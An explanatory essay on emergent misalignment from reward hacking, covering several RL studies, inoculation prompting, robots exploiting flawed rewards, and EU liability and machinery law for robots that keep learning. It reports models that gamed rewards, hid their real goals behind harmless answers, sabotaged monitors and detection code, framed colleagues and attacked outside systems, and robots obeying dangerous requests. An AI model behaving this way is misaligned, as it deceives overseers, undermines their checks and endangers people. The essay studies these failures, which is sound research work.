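Those models copied a fixed set of examples. In Anthropic's study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe the procedure, which they reproduced at the UK AI Security Institute:

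1. The researchers told a pre-trained model that certain shortcuts existed, either in its instructions or by training it on invented articles about them.
2. They trained it by reinforcement on programming tasks in which the shortcuts earned the reward.
3. Once it was cheating, they gave it six tests unrelated to those tasks.

Some of the six tests checked whether Anthropic's model would cooperate with malicious people, disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The model showed misconduct in all six, though nobody had trained it to deceive. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes two examples. When a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, then gave a harmless-sounding answer. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced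 a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

The invented articles alone did not have this effect in Anthropic's study, but in the reproduction, two of the four open models scored worse after reading them, before any reinforcement learning.

Golechha and colleagues compared their cheating models with copies that had the same reinforcement training with the shortcuts disabled. The table shows their results for two sizes of Olmo, an open model that learned about the shortcuts from the articles.

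| Model | Average misconduct over six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the worst average came from one test, framing a colleague, which contributed 10.8 (65/6) of the 12.8 points. The larger Olmo clearly did worse than its comparison copy. The result for the smaller Olmo is less certain, because its comparison copy had also drifted towards misconduct without any cheating.

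### What a cheat implies about the cheater

*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* sets out one explanation, the persona selection model, for why learning to cheat on a program would lead a model to frame a colleague. A language model learns during pre-training to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one of them as the assistant. Each training episode is then evidence about what kind of assistant would have produced that output. In human writing, people who cheat often lie as well, so training that reinforces cheating could also reinforce the other traits of a character who cheats.

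A small calculation shows how permission might change the lesson. Suppose training has to select between a scrupulous assistant and an unscrupulous one, with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the scrupulous one. By the rules of probability, each observed cheat multiplies the odds of the unscrupulous assistant by

$$\frac{P(\text{cheat}\mid\text{unscrupulous})}{P(\text{cheat}\mid\text{scrupulous})}$$

| Instruction about the shortcut | Unscrupulous assistant cheats | Scrupulous assistant cheats | Chance of "unscrupulous" after one cheat | After three |
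|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 9% | 91% |
| Strictly forbidden | 50% | 0.5% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Permitted | 90% | 90% | 1% | 1% |

These figures are invented, and a training algorithm adjusts weights instead of applying this rule. But they illustrate how a ban could backfire. If cheating still earns the reward, the model will eventually cheat despite the ban, and each time it does, it will also be disobeying an instruction. Similarly, a cup robot that takes a mug after someone has said "leave that" may learn to disregard instructions as well as to take mugs.

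*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests an explanation that relies less on character. Training changes a model only where its behaviour differs from what the training rewards or demonstrates. If an instruction already makes the model cheat, training has less to change and puts less pressure on the model to cheat everywhere. In another paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the more strongly an instruction drew out the bad behaviour before training, the better it protected the model when used during training, which fits both explanations.

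### Removing, correcting or permitting the shortcut

All three remedies in Anthropic's study helped. The most direct was to prevent the cheating, so that the model had no cheating to generalise from. This is difficult because it requires finding every shortcut, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

Ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation, only partly corrected the model's behaviour. The Decoder reports that the model then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in programming contexts. More varied safety training worked better.

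The third remedy was to tell the model during training that the shortcut was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct fell sharply. Strict warnings against cheating produced the most misconduct. Anthropic says it uses this method when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how thoroughly such remedies work in models that copied bad examples. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. The model then gave misaligned answers to under 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but the rate was 22.3 per cent when it was asked to format its answers like code. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 good conversations worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41 per cent with the code format.

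Training a model to misbehave with permission had a similar lasting effect. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. When they repeated the instruction in unrelated conversations, 11.6 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6 per cent if it had trained on another model's. In a different experiment, even an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought the unwanted behaviour back. The "legitimate request" version of the insecure code was also less harmless than it had seemed. With a classroom-style request, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, although GPT-4o almost never did.

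*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the network into an internal state close to the one the training instruction had produced. Similarity between these internal states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did.

### Models that cheated without turning bad

Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models on many kinds of programming tasks with exploitable rewards (*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, 2026). They gave the models no articles about cheating, and the models found the shortcuts themselves. Both came to cheat often, but they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except for one fault that one model had already shown before training. Introducing a strict ban on cheating partway through training didn't make them worse.

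The same two models did become broadly misaligned when they were trained to copy bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think their reinforcement training taught the models a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. The missing articles may also matter, because an article that calls different shortcuts "reward hacking" could teach a model to treat them as a single trait. A commenter on their post claimed that several earlier attempts to produce the effect by reinforcement had failed and gone unpublished. If so, published results make the spread look more common than it is.

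The evidence that permission helps is also weaker outside Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instruction, from encouragement to prohibition, and found no clear benefit from permission.

Anthropic researchers produced a more specific pattern in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks they knew could be exploited. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to get a better score, which it never did before this training. It appeared to behave well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research. This looks more like a strong drive to score well than a generally malicious character, though the drive still led to harmful behaviour.

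Other objections concern the experiments in which models copy bad examples. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that bad behaviour spread consistently beyond the narrow task in only 2 of 12 open models. It spread after the models had almost finished learning that task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the spread but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The apparent rapid reversal of the spread largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the answers.

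Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the trained model gave worse answers to test questions that were closer to its training data, and they reject the idea that it switches to an evil persona. They measured this closeness inside the original network, before any bad training. The correlation between distance and misconduct averaged −0.73 across 12 settings. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misconduct by about half on average. A developer might therefore be able to predict where a bad habit will spread.

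### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A robot policy with no language pre-training has not been trained on text that calls cheats dishonest, but it can still exploit a flawed reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from a network that judged camera images, and this network often scored opening the upper drawer as highly as opening the middle one.

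Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. If the old policy produces outcome $o$ with probability $p(o)$, the best new policy produces it with probability

$$p'(o)\propto p(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

where $r(o)$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. Suppose the cup robot leaves a cup on the table in 70 per cent of attempts, loads it into the dishwasher in 20 per cent and hides it in a cupboard in 10 per cent. A camera judge gives 0.1 for the first outcome and 0.8 for each of the others. With $\beta=0.5$, loading rises to 42 per cent and hiding to 21 per cent. Developers who watched only the success rate would see it double and might miss the cups in the cupboard.

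The researchers trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a physical arm. The table gives results from 120 trials of each.

| Training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Flawed camera reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Repaired camera reward | 18.3% | 10.8% |

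The fix recalculated the reward from images in which every object not named in the instruction was back in its original place, so the robot got no reward for moving the wrong drawer. This is the robot equivalent of removing the exploit, and it worked without human labels.

Luo and colleagues did not look for wider misconduct, and their formula gives no reason to expect any, since it favours only what the judge overrates. Permission wouldn't help such a robot either, because its policy has no concept of a rule that using the wrong drawer might break.

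### Robots built on language models

Many newer robot policies start from networks pre-trained on text and images, so they may inherit the link between cheating and bad character. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the concern to models that handle images as well as text. But no one appears to have published an experiment that tests whether teaching a language-guided robot to cheat leads to misconduct in its other work.

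The nearest tests examine whether a model's good conduct in text carries over to controlling a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models dangerous requests, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests in text, but only 18 to 25 per cent when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, depending on the type of control. Six models controlled a physical robot by directing the position of its grippers, and they refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused every request in text but refused none on the physical robot.

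Some of these failures were perception errors, such as mistaking a doll for a bag. But models that were given a list of the objects still complied, including with requests they had mostly refused in text. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested three models on 36 simulated tasks, some of them openly harmful, and recorded no refusals. They also ran five tasks once each on a physical arm, where one model drew a Nazi flag on a whiteboard.

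Both experiments show that behaviour learned in text can fail to carry over to a robot's movements, but neither measures emergent misalignment, because neither taught a model anything bad. A tendency to cheat, learned in text, might fail to carry over for the same reason. It would be unwise to rely on this, because a robot can also learn to cheat through its movements. If Li and colleagues' finding about distance holds for robots, such a habit would spread first to similar physical tasks, where a family would encounter it, and might never appear in conversation.

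Evidence on whether pre-training causes the spread is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed how the pre-training text portrayed AI, but the models were still vulnerable to the spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much misaligned data small artificial models saw in pre-training. The amount had little effect on how widely an easy bad habit spread. In models that had seen more, however, a harder habit spread almost twice as far relative to its strength on the original task. Robot makers therefore can't assume that removing stories about misbehaving machines would stop a bad habit from spreading, or that a language-based robot that learns one cheat will always start to misbehave in everything else.

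Makers should repair the reward first, because giving a robot permission to cheat doesn't remove the cheat. If they can't find every flaw, they could tell a language-guided cup robot during practice that "any way of clearing the table counts", and leave that sentence out when it works in a home. But a tired parent might say something similar, which could prompt the robot to cheat there. Before release, the makers would need to try such phrases on the robot in rooms like the one where it practised, and check the cupboards afterwards.

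## European law on products that keep learning after sale

If a maker's checks miss a bad habit and the robot hurts somebody, a court may have to decide who pays. The European Union has one law on compensation for defective products and two that set safety duties, one for machines and one for artificial intelligence (AI). All three address products that keep learning after sale, but they are too new for courts to have applied them to a robot's learned habit.

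Suppose a maker extends the cup robot's job to toys, with a reward of 1 for each toy that reaches the toy box. The maker supplies the robot to a shop in March 2027, and a family buys it. The robot keeps learning in the home, and the maker can send it updates over the internet.

One evening the robot tugs at a toy car that a four-year-old is holding, and the child lets go. Since later rewards count for less, the robot gains more by pulling than by waiting for the child to finish playing, and pulling becomes a habit. The father finds this useful at bedtime and presses the robot's "good" button whenever it takes a toy away. A month later the child holds on, falls off a step and breaks a wrist.

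### Limits on machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets safety requirements for the design of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027. Some of its requirements concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour":

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
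- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.
- Before sale, the maker must assess the hazards it can foresee from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.

The first requirement's protection depends on how the maker defines the task. Pulling a toy from a child's hands arguably falls within "put toys in the box" but clearly goes beyond "put away toys that nobody is touching". A maker that chose the broader definition would still have to assess foreseeable hazards, and a child holding a toy is easy to foresee.

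The Regulation also requires makers to prevent the machine or its operators from changing "settings or rules", including during a learning phase, if the changes could lead to hazardous situations. Read literally, this prohibits the habit in the invented case. But a neural network stores a habit in its weights, and the Regulation does not specify whether weights count as settings or rules.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess before sale. They include safety components with self-evolving behaviour that rely on machine learning, and machines with built-in systems of this kind. For those machines, the outside body assesses only the built-in systems. It would therefore examine a collision detector that keeps learning, but probably not the policy that tidies toys. If the maker relied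 on the policy to learn not to pull at people, the policy might become a safety system that needs outside assessment. A fixed force limit in a separate controller would fall into neither category, because it does not evolve.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term fits a robot that changes its own policy in the home, but it is less clear whether it covers a model like π*0.6, which its developers retrain between periods of work.

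The Regulation also might not cover the toy-tidying robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the Union's rules on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment, but its list of definitions does not include "household appliance". If the robot counts as one, those rules apply instead.

### Feedback loops under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk and that continue to learn after sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

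The toy-tidying robot is in such a loop. It pulls, the child lets go, and the robot learns from that success in the next round. It learns less about waiting the more often it pulls. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, mentions biases likely to affect people's health and safety as well as those that lead to discrimination. This supports a wider reading of "biased", though a maker might object that the word refers to discrimination.

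Article 15 would not yet bind the maker in March 2027. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that the Omnibus also stopped the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI from applying directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 15, along with the Act's rules on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP cautions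 that their effect will depend on the Commission's exact wording. Until then, makers of learning machines must meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements but have no specific duty to limit feedback loops.

Even the new requirements may not apply to the toy-tidying policy that learned to pull. The Omnibus narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation or convenience do not qualify, and the provider determines the intended purpose. The toy-tidying policy seems to be intended only for automation, even though it is the part of the robot that learned the dangerous habit.

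From August 2028, the AI Act might apply directly to a household robot with a wireless connection, because radio equipment stays on the list of products subject to the full high-risk duties. This would also depend on whether the radio rules require an outside body to assess the robot.

### When a learned habit makes a product defective

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

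The law's recitals, the numbered explanations at its start, go further. In the text prepared for signature, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), one recital states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but do not create duties by themselves.

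According to another recital, a defect is a lack of safety, not a lack of fitness for use. So a robot that tidies toys quickly and collects every available reward can still be defective if it is unsafe.

The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. The child's broken wrist qualifies. People have no claim when a robot takes their tea, unless it also breaks the mug or scalds someone.

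### Which robots the new liability rules cover

The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The original wording, reported in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), was "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive of 1985 continues to apply only to products placed on the market before 9 December. Neither directive would have covered a product first supplied on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap by changing the new Directive's wording to "after 8 December 2026".

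Which directive applies depends on when the individual robot is first supplied, which may be before a family buys it. If a maker delivers a robot to a shop in November 2026 and a family buys it in January 2027, the old directive applies.

According to the new Directive's recitals, the law should treat a product as newly supplied at the time continuous learning substantially modifies it. A robot supplied in November 2026 might therefore come under the new Directive if learning changed it enough in 2027, and the ten-year limit on claims might start again.

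Product safety rules determine when a change to a product counts as substantial. If they set no threshold, a change the robot learns is substantial only if it alters the robot's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new danger or alters or increases an existing one. It is unclear how a court would decide when a change happened if it built up over thousands of small updates.

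### What the maker would have to show

The family, acting for the child, would have to prove that the robot was defective, that the child was hurt and that the defect caused the injury. The European Union's Directive makes this easier. If the family presents a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the family shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury, such as the limit on task and movement space.

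In technically complex cases, a claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or its link to the injury, even after the maker has disclosed its evidence. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. According to the law's recitals, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

The maker can rebut each of these presumptions, and to do so it would want to produce its risk assessment, the results of its release checks, and records of what the robot learned and when. The records that the Machinery Regulation requires might not be enough, because they cover the decisions of safety systems and not every action the policy selects. The maker is also allowed to delete them after a year, whereas the family has three years to sue once they know about the injury, the defect and who is liable. A maker would therefore be wise to keep fuller records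 for longer. If a robot lacks logging equipment that the law requires, the court must presume a defect.

The manufacturer's most obvious defence, that the habit did not exist when it supplied the robot, would probably fail. The Directive normally allows this defence, but not when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The recitals explicitly mention machine-learning algorithms.

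A defence that the defect arose after sale might work better for a robot that the maker could no longer update. But the family could reply that the defect had been there from the start, because the robot's reward did not depend on whether a child was holding the toy.

The maker could also try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the maker's own ignorance is no excuse. Researchers had for years been publishing examples of learners that exploit incomplete rewards, which would make this defence difficult. The maker could answer that the habit formed in one home after release, so testing the robot beforehand could not have revealed it. The outcome would then depend largely on whether the court regarded the defect as the incomplete reward or the particular habit. It may also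 vary by country, because the Directive lets member states keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for specific kinds of product.

Sometimes another company supplies the robot's policy, as Physical Intelligence does through its servers. If that policy were defective, the family could claim full compensation from either company but could not collect it twice.

### An owner who taught the robot badly

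The maker will probably blame the father, who rewarded the robot for taking toys from his child. Under the Directive, a third party's actions do not reduce the compensation a maker owes for a defective product. Fault by the injured person, or by somebody for whom the injured person is responsible, can reduce it.

| Who was hurt | Who taught the robot badly | Effect on the maker's liability |
|---|---|---|
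| Child | Father | None, if the father counts as a third party |
| Visitor | Father | None |
| Father | Father | Court may reduce it or remove it |
| Father | His child | Court may reduce it or remove it, if the child was at fault |

Under this wording, the father's fault in the invented case would not reduce the child's compensation, because the child is not responsible for him. If the damage came to €10,000 and a court found the father 40 per cent to blame, the maker would still owe the child the full €10,000. National law would determine whether the maker could recover €4,000 from the father. If the robot had injured the father instead, the court could cut his compensation to €6,000.

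The father's lessons could matter more at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the robot was defective. The court must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. A tired parent pressing "good" at bedtime is easy to predict. If the father had instead spent weeks deliberately training the robot to wrench things from people's hands, the maker could argue more convincingly that nobody is entitled to expect a robot to withstand such training. If the court agreed, the maker would owe nothing under the Directive.

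A warning in the manual not to reward snatching would not make an otherwise defective robot safe, and the maker could not use a contract to avoid liability to the child.

The father would not become a manufacturer by retraining his own robot, because he does not supply it commercially. A firm that retrained used robots and sold them could become a manufacturer if it had substantially modified them outside the original maker's control. But a maker's control includes modifications that the maker authorises or consents to. By fitting a "good" button, the maker may have consented to whatever people teach the robot with it.

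To recover money from the father, the maker would also need evidence that his lessons contributed to the habit. The maker could train two copies of the robot from their factory state on the family's recordings, one with his button presses and one without. If only the copy trained with the presses learned to pull, that would be strong evidence that his lessons contributed. Here both copies would probably learn to pull, because the maker's own reward already favoured it.
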